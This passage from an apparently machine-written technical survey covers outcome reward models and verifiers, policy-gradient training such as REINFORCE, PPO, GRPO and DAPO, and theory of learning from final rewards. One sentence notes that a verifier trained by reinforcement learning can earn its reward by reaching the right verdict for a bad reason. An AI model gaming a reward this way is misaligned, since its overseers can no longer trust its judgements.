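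### Verifiers trained on pairs

V-STaR keeps the outcome labels but changes both the data and the loss. Hosseini and colleagues ran three rounds, and in each round the generator wrote 16 solutions per problem. They added the correct solutions to the generator's training data and all the solutions to the verifier's. As the generator improved, its wrong solutions became harder to spot, so the verifier got better training data than one fixed generator would have provided.

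"V-STaR: Training Verifiers for Self-Taught Reasoners" trained a verifier with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model to give preferred responses a higher probability, relative to a reference model, than rejected ones. Each training pair consisted of a correct solution, which was preferred, and an incorrect solution to the same problem. A solution's score is the probability that the trained verifier gives it. With LLaMA2 models, test accuracy was 4 to 17 percentage points higher than with earlier methods of self-improvement and verification. Because the verifier learns from comparisons, it is an outcome reward model (ORM) only in the loose sense. One drawback is that a problem provides no pairs if the generator always or never solves it.

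### Verifiers that write a critique

An ORM with a scoring head reads a solution and outputs a score without using the model's ability to generate text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a question after the solution, asking whether the answer is correct, and trains the model to reply "Yes" or "No" to match the outcome label. The score is the probability of "Yes". This makes verification ordinary next-token prediction, so the same model can also be trained to write correct solutions.

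The larger change is that the verifier can reason about the solution in a written critique before giving its verdict. Critiques vary between samples, so the researchers sampled 32 per solution and averaged the probabilities of "Yes". For training, they had a language model write critiques with a correct solution for reference, and kept only those whose verdict matched the outcome label. The label therefore affects the critique's reasoning only through the verdict.

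In one example, a person cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. Two of these cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. The solution treats $10 as the price of the pair, so it counts $8 for both and gives the saving as $42 instead of $34. A verifier with a scoring head gave this solution a score of 0.999. The critique-writing verifier found the line with the error, and its averaged score was 0.0015. Across GSM8K, choosing solutions with the critique-writing verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The method takes a lot of compute, since ranking 32 solutions with 32 critiques each requires 1,024 critiques per problem.

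### Scores from a ratio of probabilities

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to train on outcome labels and obtain a score for every step as a by-product. They use two language models, a trained one, *π*, and a fixed reference, *π*ref, and define the score of a solution *y* as

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

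where *β* is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. The score is positive when the trained model gives the solution a higher probability than the reference does. Training can use pairs, as DPO does, or it can turn *r* into a probability and apply cross-entropy with the outcome label, which works even with a single solution per problem. Because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. Adding up the terms that belong to one step gives that step's score.

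The partial sums also have an interpretation. If *q*ₜ is the sum over the first *t* tokens, then

$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

The expectation is over the reference model's possible completions of the solution, and the quantity inside it is *π*(*y*)/*π*ref(*y*). Averaging over these completions cancels their probabilities under the reference model and leaves their probabilities under the trained model. Those add up to one, so only the ratio for the prefix remains. The result is a kind of value that lies between the average final score from that point and the highest possible one, and *β* determines where.

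This identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the score of the whole solution, but the step scores are informative only if training has made the whole-solution score track correctness. The experiments suggest that training often does this. Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each and selected better solutions than they did with their own version of *Math-Shepherd*, which took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy variant. Adding step labels afterwards did not improve the results, though the researchers caution that those labels came from continuations and were noisy.

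Scoring with this method requires running both the trained model and the reference model, although leaving out the reference model at this stage hardly changed the results. Training with DPO also reduced the share of 500 competition problems that the model solved by itself from 45.2% to 25.8%. Other researchers have since used log-ratio step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Outcome reward models for code and tools

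Recent ORMs often output a word, as generative verifiers do. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats verifiers that return a score directly and verifiers that write text before answering "Yes" or "No" as two standard types of ORM. The older type, which returns a score directly, is still used. For example, *MASPRM* (2025), which deals with groups of cooperating models, gives its ORM a scoring head, trains it on complete transcripts, and never applies it to unfinished ones.

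Much of the recent work concerns agents that write software. An ORM can be useful there because a new bug report usually comes without tests to check the repair. Shum and colleagues labelled agents' rollouts by running tests that failed before the repair and should pass after it. Their verifier reads the whole rollout and outputs YES or NO, and the score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of the two words. Length was a major obstacle, since only 12.5% of the rollouts fit in a verifier that could read 32,000 tokens, compared with 99.5% at 128,000 tokens. Choosing the attempt with the highest score out of 32 raised the share of problems that one agent solved from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

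Speed is another reason to avoid running tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that its reward model chooses among programs about as well as methods based on unit tests and is ten times faster. General-purpose verifiers can help with both code and mathematics. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that best-of-N selection raised accuracy from 23.5% to 33.0% on a set of software issues and from 71.5% to 90.0% on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition.

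Developers have also begun to train critique-writing verifiers by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on outcome labels. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), the verifier reasons about a coding rollout and then answers YES or NO. Only about 9% of the training examples included written reasoning to imitate. On the rest, the verifier received +1 if its verdict agreed with the unit tests and −1 if it did not. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses the same reward for a verifier of mathematics solutions. On one benchmark, accuracy with its four-billion-parameter version rose from 73.8% with 32 candidates to 79.0% with 128, with no decline over the range tested. This kind of training removes most of the need for example critiques, but it leaves the verifier's reasoning unsupervised, like the reasoning in the solutions it judges, so a verifier can earn the reward by reaching the right verdict for a bad reason.

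For agents that use outside tools, the "solution" may be a single structured tool call. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, had 11 models write such calls and kept those that differed from the reference. This gave 180,000 training examples, each pairing a correct call with an incorrect one. The researchers call their verifiers ORMs, although they learn from pairs. In one example from the test set, the only error is a player count of 5 where the user's request implied 6. Treating every difference from the reference as an error is simple, but it would also penalise a different call that does the same job.

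Outside benchmarks, outcome labels can be hard to obtain because users seldom report whether an agent's work was good. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trains a verifier to predict 24 features of an agent's behaviour that are visible in the interaction record, along with the user's feedback when there is any. On problems where the ranking could affect the result, using this verifier to choose among eight attempts beat a random choice by 15.9 points. The behavioural features make up for the missing labels, but they include someone's judgement of what good work looks like.

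A verifier that is good at selecting solutions may still provide poor rewards for training. Shum and colleagues had two verifiers that improved best-of-N selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but in training the policy learns from the scores of all its attempts, and the unsuccessful verifier often gave failed attempts high scores and successful ones low scores. Its scores were also about three times as far from the true success rates as the other verifier's. The best results came from adding a good verifier's score to the test result. A policy trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone.

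## How one final reward becomes a training signal for every token

A checker returns one number for a whole rollout, and training has to use that number to adjust the probability of every token the model wrote. The simplest way is to keep the rollouts that reached the right answer and train the model to imitate them.

### Imitating the correct rollouts

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method and only a handful of worked examples to teach a model to reason. The model, called the Self-Taught Reasoner, writes a solution to every training problem, and a program discards the solutions with wrong final answers. Fine-tuning the model on the remaining solutions raises the probability of each token in them, and the improved model then attempts the problems again. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original pretrained model, to limit overfitting.

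The loop derives from expert iteration, a 2017 technique in which an "apprentice" program learns from a slower "expert" and then takes the expert's place. In STaR, the answer filter is the only expert. Uesato and colleagues use a similar loop.

A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so progress stops once the model solves no new problems. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint from the training example. With a six-billion-parameter model, STaR reached 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 68.8% without the hints and 60.0% for a model trained to answer directly. On GSM8K it reached only 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

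It also matters which version of the model writes the solutions. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning on correct solutions from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct solutions from the current one. The two methods did about equally well early on, but using the current model's solutions worked clearly better later, when they no longer resembled the initial model's.

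Filtering makes no use of the wrong rollouts, although they show what the policy should do less often. Policy-gradient methods can use both.

### The policy gradient for a reward at the end

Let *q* be a problem, *y* a rollout of *T* tokens, and *R*(*y*) its reward, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The policy has parameters *θ* and writes *y* with probability *π*θ(*y* | *q*). Training should increase the expected reward *J*, which here is the probability of solving the problem. The gradient of *J* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases it fastest:

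$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)\bigr]$$

The first sum runs over every possible rollout, which is far too many to compute. The second step uses the identity ∇*π* = *π* ∇log *π* to turn the sum into an average over rollouts that the policy writes itself, and a sample can estimate an average. The probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

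$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Bigl[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})\Bigr]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more probable, and the reward multiplies every term by the same number. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes placing the whole reward on the last token as standard practice. This doesn't change the formula, because the reward still to come after any earlier token is all of *R*. The formula doesn't use the derivative of *R*, so the reward can come from any program, including one that runs unit tests.

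This estimator is the core of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. If correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the wrong ones contribute nothing to the gradient and the correct ones contribute the same gradient as in imitation learning. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe STaR as an approximate policy gradient. It is approximate because it uses the model's most probable solution instead of random samples and takes several gradient steps on the same data.

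### What happens to irrelevant tokens

In the 147 kg kennel rollout, the word "together" gets the same factor as the multiplication by three dogs. The method still works on average because correct rollouts contain irrelevant choices made either way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy writes "so" or "therefore" before the total equally often and succeeds 40% of the time either way. Correct rollouts with "so" make "so" more probable, and correct rollouts with "therefore" make "so" less probable by the same amount. These updates cancel in the long run because both kinds of rollout are equally common. The updates to the first line don't cancel, because the policy succeeds 70% of the time after "5 × 3 = 15 kg a day" and 15% of the time after "5 × 7 = 35 kg a week". Training makes the first of these lines more probable.

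The general argument fixes the text before token *t*. Let *V* be the value at that point and *V*(*y*ₜ) the value after the policy adds *y*ₜ. The average contribution of this token to the gradient is

$$\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t)\,V(y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)=\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t)\,\bigl(V(y_t)-V\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

where *π*θ(*y*ₜ) is short for the probability of *y*ₜ given the earlier text. Subtracting *V* changes nothing, because the sum of *π* ∇log *π* over all possible tokens equals the sum of ∇*π*, and the probabilities always add up to one, so that sum is zero. The difference *V*(*y*ₜ) − *V* is the token's advantage. Each rollout multiplies every token by the full reward, but over many rollouts the average effect is the same as multiplying each token by its own advantage.

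Applying one final reward to every token makes the update noisy. About 40 of 100 rollouts are correct, and 23 of the correct ones could easily contain "so" and 17 "therefore" by chance. The update would then favour "so" for no reason. A long rollout contains many such choices. If the log-odds of each choice were a separate parameter, and the policy had only the two openings above, the real push towards the better opening would be about 0.14, while the random pushes on 1,000 irrelevant choices would have a combined length of about 1.0.

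Schulman, Moritz and colleagues note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) that this variance grows with the number of steps, because the estimate mixes each action's effect with those of all the others. More rollouts reduce the noise, but only by a factor of the square root of their number.

### Subtracting a baseline

A cheaper way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline *b* from the reward:

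$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(R(y)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})\Bigr]$$

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient the same, because the baseline multiplies the sum of ∇*π* over all possible tokens, which is zero. The baseline may depend on the problem and on the text before the token, but not on the token itself.

With a baseline of 0.4 for the kennel problem, a correct rollout counts +0.6 and a wrong one −0.4, so wrong rollouts now contribute too. In the example of "so" and "therefore", the variance of each rollout's contribution falls by 40%. For an irrelevant choice like this one, the reduction equals the success rate, so a baseline removes 95% of the variance on a problem the policy solves 95% of the time and almost none on one it solves 1% of the time.

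Most algorithms now used to train reasoning models apply this formula. They differ mainly in how they estimate *R* − *b* and how they keep each update small.

### Leave-one-out baselines

If the policy writes *K* rollouts for the same problem, the average reward of the others can serve as the baseline for each one:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=\frac{K}{K-1}\bigl(R_i-\bar R\bigr)$$

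where *R̄* is the average over all *K*. In a group of eight with two correct, a correct rollout gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Leaving out the rollout's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the tokens it is applied to. As the second form shows, including it would only shrink every advantage by the constant factor (*K* − 1)/*K*, which a higher learning rate can undo.

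Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this estimator, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), to training chat models. They argued that it makes sense to treat the whole response as a single action when only complete responses earn a reward. The usual worry about noise comes from policies that start random, whereas a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each point. In their experiments, plain REINFORCE had win rates 3.2 to 20.3 points higher than PPO, the more elaborate standard method at the time. The tasks were dialogue and summarisation, with a reward model trained on human preferences, so the results are weaker evidence about reasoning traces that run to tens of thousands of tokens.

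### A learned critic: PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a baseline that changes along the rollout. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value *V*(*s*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the problem plus everything written before token *t*. To turn these values into advantages, PPO usually relies on the generalized advantage estimation of Schulman and colleagues:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

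Here *r*ₜ is the reward for token *t*. The discount *γ* lowers the weight of later rewards, and *λ* controls how much the estimate relies on what actually happened as opposed to the critic's predictions. With both set to 1 and a reward only at the end, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\hat A_t=\bigl(V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\bigr)+\bigl(V(s_{t+2})-V(s_{t+1})\bigr)+\dots+\bigl(R-V(s_T)\bigr)=R-V(s_t)$$

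The estimated advantage of each token is the final reward minus the value just before that token. In the kennel solution, with each line treated as one action, the value is 0.40 at the start and 0.70 after the first line. If the rollout succeeds, the estimate is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 for the first line and 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 for the second. The first line's true advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, so 0.60 is too high. But 30 of every 100 rollouts that begin with this line fail, and in those its estimate is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. The average is 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.30.

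If the critic is right, setting *λ* to 0 gives the first line 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, regardless of how the rest of the rollout turns out. If the critic is wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data will not remove the bias. With *λ* = 1, the average gradient is correct however bad the critic is. Values in between are a compromise that suits short rollouts better than long ones. At *λ* = 0.95, the final reward has a direct weight of only 0.6% on a token 100 positions before the end and practically none on a token 1,000 positions before it, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues tried four settings between 0 and 1 and found that the reward fell steadily as they lowered *λ*.

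PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, during which the policy moves away from the version that wrote them. Let *ρ*ₜ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)$$

where "clip" limits *ρ*ₜ to the given range. On the first step *ρ*ₜ is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. With *ε* = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving any push once it has become 1.2 times as probable as before. Ahmadian and colleagues found that this limit took effect for less than 5% of the loss on average, and that training went about as well without it.

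The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. Shao and colleagues also point out that a critic is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward.

### Group comparison: GRPO

Shao and colleagues dropped the critic and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of *G* solutions to a problem, and every token of solution *i* gets the same advantage:

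$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. This advantage goes into PPO's clipped objective, which GRPO averages first over the tokens of each solution and then over the group:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Bigl\{\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\bigr)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Bigr\}\Bigr]$$

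The length of solution *i* in tokens is |*y*ᵢ|. The last term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from drifting from a frozen copy of itself, and *β* sets its strength. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) states that GRPO differs from PPO only in how it constructs the advantage. In the original experiments, with 64 solutions per question and scores from a learned reward model, GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

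Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Every token of a correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The table gives the same calculation for other groups of eight, along with the result of subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

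| Correct of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO: correct / wrong | Mean subtracted only: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no correct / 0 | no correct / 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 / no wrong | 0 / no wrong |

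In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes no reward gradient. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) For a problem that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success, and the rest use computation without producing a reward gradient. At a success rate of 95%, 44% of groups of 16 are entirely correct and also produce no reward gradient. These percentages don't measure how much this limits large training runs in practice.

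GRPO does not estimate the value of partial solutions, so a correct line in a failed solution gets the same advantage, −0.58, as the error. Only comparison with many other rollouts corrects this. Methods for assigning finer credit try to estimate each step's contribution more directly.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that two of GRPO's divisions are not part of the policy gradient. One divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives more weight to problems that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves.

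In large groups, the standard deviation of the rewards for a problem with success rate *p* approaches √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so dividing by it multiplies the gradient of *p* by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This multiplier is the derivative of 2 arcsin √*p*, so apart from clipping, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √*p* instead of *p*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) credits this result to earlier work and extends it to small groups. The multiplier is 2 for a problem with a 50% success rate and about 10 for one with a 1% success rate, so an equal gain in *p* counts about five times as much on the harder problem.

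Dividing by the standard deviation raises the average size of the advantages from 0.22 to 0.66 in a 7–1 group and from 0.50 to 1.00 in an even split. The lopsided group's weight therefore rises from 44% to 66% of the even split's. Practitioners' accounts sometimes overstate this effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that very easy and very hard problems get larger advantages than evenly split ones. In the table, that is true only of the one rollout that differs from the other seven, which gets 2.65, compared with 1.00 for a rollout in an even split.

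The division makes GRPO a poor estimator of the gradient of average accuracy. Someone who cares most about problems at the edge of the policy's ability might still want the extra weight it gives to rare successes. But it also gives extra weight to rare failures on easy problems, which is harder to justify.

### Dividing by length

The other division is by the length of each solution. If two wrong solutions of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. Training therefore favours long solutions among the wrong ones and short solutions among the correct ones.

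The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and similar models grew longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the models were learning skills such as self-correction. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from the bias introduced by dividing by response length. They propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which replaces the length with a constant and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each response's advantage is then its reward minus the group mean, which is the leave-one-out estimator up to the factor *G*/(*G* − 1).

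They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with each version. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter, which saved tokens, but its accuracy only matched GRPO's. The researchers also found the length division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it, so training runs that used PPO may have had the same bias. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that leave the division out.

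### Discarding uninformative groups

*DAPO* (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation and makes other changes. Dynamic sampling discards every group that is all correct or all wrong and keeps generating until the batch is full of mixed groups. During the project's early training, the share of all-correct groups kept rising, which left fewer and fewer useful problems in each batch.

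DAPO also changes the length weighting by averaging over all the tokens in a group, so that a token in a long solution counts as much as a token in a short one. It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, while a token at 0.9 had no effective limit, and the policy's solutions soon became nearly identical. Automatically penalizing rollouts that hit the length limit can punish sound reasoning that was merely too long, so the developers first excluded these rollouts from training and then added a penalty that grows gradually near the limit.

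The developers added the changes one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition:

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + excluding rollouts cut off at the limit | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

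Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but it was added last, so the table doesn't show how much it would have helped alone. It also requires more generation per batch, a drawback that *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about. But the DAPO developers say that a few very long rollouts usually determine how long generation takes, and their run reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

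*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that when only mixed groups count (those with both correct and incorrect answers), the group mean is a biased estimate of the success rate, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For a problem with a 0.1% success rate, any mixed group of 16 has a mean of at least 6.25%. The objection is correct for individual advantages but matters less for the average gradient, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero anyway. If the system draws problems at random, discarding those groups mainly makes each step larger and leaves its average direction unchanged.

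### Recipes in 2026

No single formula had become standard by late 2026. Common practice is to start from GRPO and change a few of its terms. *What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as the usual fixes. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* calls GRPO particularly popular for reasoning tasks and also covers newer variants, such as Group Sequence Policy Optimization, that change the probability ratio but keep the group comparison.

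Training recipes from 2026 adopt different fixes to GRPO. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics questions, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, uses DAPO's clipping, and excludes rollouts cut off at the length limit. *STAR* (2026), a recipe for very small models that call software functions (unrelated to the 2022 method), keeps GRPO's divisions by standard deviation and response length but discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. *SmartThinker* (2026) averages the loss over all tokens, as DAPO does. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO.

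There is more agreement about dropping the KL penalty. It was meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and a checker doesn't have that limitation. Lambert notes that many reasoning projects turn the penalty off entirely. *Aryabhata 2* dropped it because the reference model did not fit in the memory of its two processors.

### Counting the information

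Whichever estimator a project uses, the checker contributes very little information. A reward that is either 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, whether the rollout has 500 tokens or 23,000. It carries the full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate *p*, the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0.81 bits at 25%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.011 at 0.1%. Step labels carry more, though perhaps less than one would expect. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, the labels on a ten-step solution record only where the first mistake is, if there is one. That leaves 11 possibilities, or at most 3.5 bits.

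The rollouts contain far more than one bit, but the policy wrote them, so without the rewards they carry no information about which solutions are right. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) put the limit on this information at *k* bits for *k* rollouts of one problem. In supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, by contrast, the model has to fit every token, including wording that has no bearing on the answer. The researchers reasoned that if reinforcement learning provides so little information, a very small change to the model might be enough to store it.

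To test this, they froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters. They added a correction built from fixed random matrices to each weight matrix, and trained only the numbers that set how much each random matrix contributes. Many weight matrices shared the same trained numbers, which kept the total very small. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and with 120 it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

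The run used 7,500 problems, four rollouts per problem and three passes, so the checker supplied at most 90,000 bits. The 13 trained numbers can store 208 bits. The limit of one bit per rollout therefore did not restrict learning here, since the rewards contained hundreds of times more information than the update could store. The result shows that a 208-bit update was enough to change this model's behaviour a great deal.

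Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Part of the rise from 76% may reflect an even smaller change, learning to handle a particular prompt or answer format, because the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in a second set of experiments with a different set-up. But format is unlikely to explain everything. In that second set-up, training the 13 numbers on harder problems raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter.

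The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less clear-cut than it looks, because reinforcement learning trained on the model's own solutions while fine-tuning used the dataset's. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Fine-tuning 13 parameters on the model's own correct solutions, as in STaR, would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the text.

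The result also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. One would expect both patterns if a few hundred bits can select a skill that a model already has but cannot teach it a new one.

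## What mathematical theory says about learning from outcomes alone

### A tree with one correct path

Suppose a problem takes *H* steps, each step offers two choices, and only one of the 2ᴴ possible paths leads to the right answer. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2ᴴ. For 20 steps, that is about one in a million, so the policy needs about a million rollouts on average to earn its first reward. A policy that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and needs about eight rollouts.

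Pretraining gives a language model something like the second policy. It also makes small improvements easier to detect from the reward. Raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 91% raises the success rate from 12% to 15%, whereas going from 50% to 51% raises it only from about 0.95 in a million to 1.4 in a million. This advantage shrinks as the number of steps grows. Over 200 steps, 90% accuracy per step gives less than one success in a billion rollouts, and a 12% success rate requires about 99% accuracy per step.

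If the learner also finds out where its first mistake was, it can correct one choice at a time. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that, on a tree with *H* steps and few correct paths, standard policy optimisation with only a final reward needs at least about 2ᴴ/*H* samples to learn a near-optimal policy. If the correct steps before the first mistake also earn a reward, about *H* samples are enough. For 20 steps, these bounds are roughly 52,000 and 20 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

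Failed rollouts seem to contain such partial progress. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong rollouts from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and that these correct beginnings made up 34% of the steps on average. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. Some of these successes may have come from having more attempts, since 32 continuations from each of up to 32 beginnings add as many as 1,024.

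### Recovering step rewards from totals

The tree is an extreme case, because a failure on one path reveals almost nothing about the others. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether learning from outcome supervision is harder than learning from process supervision in general. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of rollouts from an existing policy and cannot generate more. Every step has a reward, and the rewards in a rollout add up to a total between 0 and 1. The data include each step's reward under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision.

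The amount of data needed depends on coverage, which is how well the existing rollouts represent what a new policy would do. There are two ways to measure it:

$$C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{h}\sup_{s_h,a_h}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{off}}(s_h,a_h)},\qquad C_{\text{traj}}=\sup_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{off}}(\tau)}$$

State-action coverage, *C*sa, compares how often the new policy *π* and the old policy take a given action in a given state. Trajectory coverage, *C*traj, compares how often they produce a given complete rollout *τ*. A large value of either means poor coverage.

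Suppose the state records only the step number, the old policy picks one of two actions at random, and the new policy always picks the first. At each step, the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to pick the first action, so *C*sa is 2. But over H steps, it is 2ᴴ times as likely to produce the rollout made up entirely of first actions, so for 20 steps *C*traj is about a million.

With step rewards, good state-action coverage is usually enough. With totals only, the obvious analysis requires trajectory coverage, which is why many researchers expected outcome supervision to be much harder. Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is enough here too. Their method looks for a function *r* that gives every action in every state a reward, so that the sums match the observed totals *R* as closely as possible:

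$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Bigl(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Bigr)^2$$

This is like working out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items but print only the total. You can't learn much from one receipt, but the same items appear in many combinations. The learner estimates the step rewards from half of the data, uses those estimates to label the steps in the other half, and passes the labeled half to any algorithm designed for step rewards.

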